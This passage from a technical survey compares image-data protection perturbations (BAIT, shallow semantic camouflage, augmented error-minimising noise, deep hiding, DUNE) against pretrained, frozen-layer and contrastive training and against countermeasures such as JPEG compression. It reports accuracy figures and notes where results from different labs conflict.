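| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

With TUE, the pretrained network lost almost no accuracy. GUE seems to remain effective, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% on the same kind of noise. These figures may understate how much accuracy a pretrained network can recover, because the fine-tuning procedure was probably weak. It reached 84.10% on clean images, about ten points below what other groups get from a ResNet-18 without pretraining.

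The explanation fits the shortcut account. A pretrained network already has features for recognising the real content, so the shortcut loses much of its advantage. As the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, one by one, the protection gradually returned. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training. On images with error-minimising noise, the parameters of a randomly initialised network soon stopped changing, while those of the pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean images. The pretrained network's test accuracy also rose along with its training accuracy.

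Computing the old noise on a pretrained surrogate does not solve the problem. Accuracy was still 59.84% with error-minimising noise made this way and 56.08% with the robust kind. BAIT, short for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets", changes the objective instead. With one pattern $\delta^i$ for each class $i$, it solves

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),\qquad i\ne j.$$

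On the right, a pretrained surrogate learns from correctly labelled images that each carry the pattern for their own class. On the left, the protector adds the truck pattern to an image of a frog and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate classifies the image as a truck. The pattern has to override content that the surrogate already recognises, so it should also override that content during the trainer's fine-tuning.

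BAIT uses harder wrong classes as the calculation proceeds, starting with the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then moving to random classes and finally to the least likely one. Using only the first stage left accuracy at 23.68%, compared with 14.40% for all three. BAIT thus achieves a large gain in protection without increasing the L∞ budget.

Strong JPEG compression undoes most of the protection. The pretrained network's accuracy was 27.48% with compression at quality 20, but rose to 68.08% at quality 10, about six points below the 73.95% for clean images compressed in the same way. The paper discounts this result because compression at quality 10 leaves obvious visual artefacts, but these matter little to a trainer, who can train on the compressed images and keep the originals for viewing. Accuracy stayed below 22% with three standard augmentations, including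 CutMix and MixUp. The paper reports no results for adversarial training or purification.

### Perturbations that pass through frozen layers

A trainer can also freeze the early layers of a pretrained network, so that only the later layers learn. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that this severely weakens protection. With autoregressive noise on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 79.27% accuracy when the first two of its four blocks were frozen, but only 12.41% when the last two were frozen.

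The frozen early layers of a pretrained network can filter out perturbations, an effect called semantic filtering. Early layers trained on photographs respond mainly to broad structures, while most perturbations have relatively more energy in the middle and high frequencies. Unlike the early layers of a network trained from scratch, frozen layers cannot adapt to these patterns. After the first two blocks of one such pretrained network, the features of clean and perturbed images were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.98.

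Their remedy, shallow semantic camouflage, gives the surrogate early layers that behave like pretrained ones. In each round, the surrogate first trains on perturbed images to minimise

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|G\big(\phi_s(x+\delta)\big)-G\big(\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi_s$ stands for the surrogate's early layers, $\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those of a fixed pretrained network and $\lambda$ for the weight of the second term. $G$ is the Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same places in an image. The method then adjusts the noise with signed-gradient steps to lower the surrogate's ordinary loss and clips it to 8/255. Because the second term holds the early layers near their pretrained behaviour, the noise must find a route through them.

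With the new noise, ResNet-18 reached 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its early layers were pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen. It reached 46.88% with the best of seven older methods and 65.19% with error-minimising noise. When the network was trained from scratch, the new noise held it to 12.34%, about the same as the strongest older methods did. The new noise therefore improves protection against the pretrained network at the same L∞ budget, but the protection is far from complete.

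Wang, Ni and colleagues also strengthened the filter. They attached extra classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, so that those layers learned to discard anything unrelated to an image's class. Accuracy rose to 47.17%, and to 55.29% at the strongest setting, compared with 80.57% for error-minimising noise at the same setting. This was the strongest countermeasure they tried. They report no image-quality scores and no tests with compression, purification or adversarial training.

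The protector also does not know which pretrained network the trainer will use. Noise tailored to one set of ImageNet parameters reduced accuracy to about 28% when the trainer used the same parameters, but only to 45% or higher when the trainer's network came from a different pretraining run.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network's features without labels. The trainer makes two randomly altered copies of each image, by cropping it, recolouring it or turning it grey, and trains the network to produce similar features for the two copies and different features for different images. The trainer then uses the labels to fit a simple classifier to those features. A pattern that works by predicting the label therefore has no label to predict while the network is learning its features.

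*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) tested existing perturbations with SimCLR, a common contrastive method. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 91.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 89.0% with error-minimising noise, 88.8% with autoregressive noise, 86.7% with the one-pixel shortcut and 90.6% with synthetic coloured blocks. Only adversarial noise lowered accuracy substantially, to 48.4% for the targeted kind and 41.5% for the untargeted kind.

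They looked for the difference in the features. One of their measures is alignment, the average squared distance between the features of an image's two altered copies:

$$\mathcal{A}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\big\|^2,$$

where $g$ computes the features and $\pi$ and $\tau$ are random alterations. The larger the gap in alignment between clean and perturbed images, the lower the accuracy, with a correlation of −0.82 over 16 kinds of noise. A large gap means that the network represents the two kinds of image differently, so a classifier fitted to perturbed images doesn't carry over to clean ones.

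Earlier attacks on contrastive learning optimised its loss directly, which is slow, and some gave no protection against ordinary supervised training. Wang, Zhu and Gao compute error-minimising and adversarial noise with the existing supervised procedures, but apply contrastive learning's strong random alterations to the images as they do so. Training a supervised network on strongly altered images also lowers the contrastive loss, so noise computed on such a network affects both kinds of training. Of these alterations, greyscale strengthens error-minimising noise the most. Adding strong greyscale alone lowered SimCLR accuracy from 83.5% to 58.7%, and using all the alterations lowered it to 52.4%.

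Each method is judged by the weakest protection it gives across supervised training and four contrastive algorithms, since a trainer could try all five and keep the best network. All the noise stays within 8/255.

| Noise | Dataset | Supervised training | Best of five algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Untargeted adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 9.6% | 44.0% |
| Augmented error-minimising | CIFAR-10 | 18.9% | 58.6% |
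| Augmented adversarial, targeted | CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 43.3% |
| Augmented adversarial, untargeted | CIFAR-10 | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| None | ImageNet, 100 classes | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Augmented error-minimising | ImageNet, 100 classes | 5.1% | 7.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the version with the best worst-case protection is much weaker against supervised training than the original untargeted noise. For small images, a fixed noise budget apparently forces some compromise between protecting against different training algorithms. There is little sign of this compromise on ImageNet, where 7.5% across five algorithms is an impressive result for noise of 8/255.

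Deep hiding did not protect against contrastive learning. In Meng and colleagues' test, SimCLR reached 71.27% accuracy when trained on images protected by deep hiding and 74.03% when trained on clean ones. They also found that targeted adversarial noise left SimCLR at 72.01%, which conflicts with the large drop that Wang, Zhu and Gao measured. The way the final classifier was fitted might explain the conflict, because fitting it to clean images avoids part of the damage, but Meng and colleagues do not describe how they fitted theirs.

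### The methods side by side

The next table covers only ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a fully perturbed CIFAR-10. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Method | Limit | PSNR | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Strong JPEG | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hiding | L∞ 8/255 | 33.55 dB | 10.08% | 82.21% | 83.98% | 87.38% |
| Deep hiding, not clipped | no L∞ limit | 31.76 dB | 10.00% | 10.00% | 72.97% | – |
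| DUNE | L∞ 8/255 plus colour shift | – | 13.26% | 24.96% | 28.88% | 26.73% |
| Shallow semantic camouflage | L∞ 8/255 | – | 12.34% | – | – | – |
| BAIT | L∞ 8/255 | – | 10.18% | – | – | – |
| Augmented error-minimising | L∞ 8/255 | – | 18.9% | – | – | – |
| Augmented adversarial, targeted | L∞ 8/255 | – | 9.2% | – | – | – |

DUNE's missing PSNR value matters more than those of the last four methods, because without it we can't tell how much DUNE's resistance reduces image quality. For the last four, the L∞ limit guarantees at least 30.1 dB. The results for pretrained networks don't belong in the table, because BAIT's trainer adjusts every layer while the trainer in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* freezes the early ones.

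Comparisons between laboratories are also unreliable. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran deep hiding themselves, adversarial training reached 49.37%, not 82.21%. Orthogonal projection reached 82.67% in their test and 10.00% in Meng and colleagues'. Leaving out the clipping might explain the first difference, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't say they left it out, and it wouldn't obviously explain the second.

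Among deep hiding, DUNE, BAIT and shallow semantic camouflage, only DUNE has published results against a trainer who knew how the perturbation worked. That knowledge raised the trainer's best accuracy by about ten points. Wang, Zhu and Gao's trainer could choose among five algorithms, but none of them targets their noise. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in their survey of protective perturbations, where most methods had been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents. They warn that success against an uninformed opponent is little evidence of success against an informed one.

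A trainer who knew how the images were protected would have promising ways to try removing the protection. Deep hiding's blocks can also run backwards to estimate the original photograph, so a trainer who obtained the hiding network, or trained a similar one on public images, could try to undo the hiding. Clipping would make the result inexact. BAIT gives every image in a class a shared pattern, so orthogonal projection might work against it as it did against other class-wise noise, but *When Priors Backfire* does not report that test.
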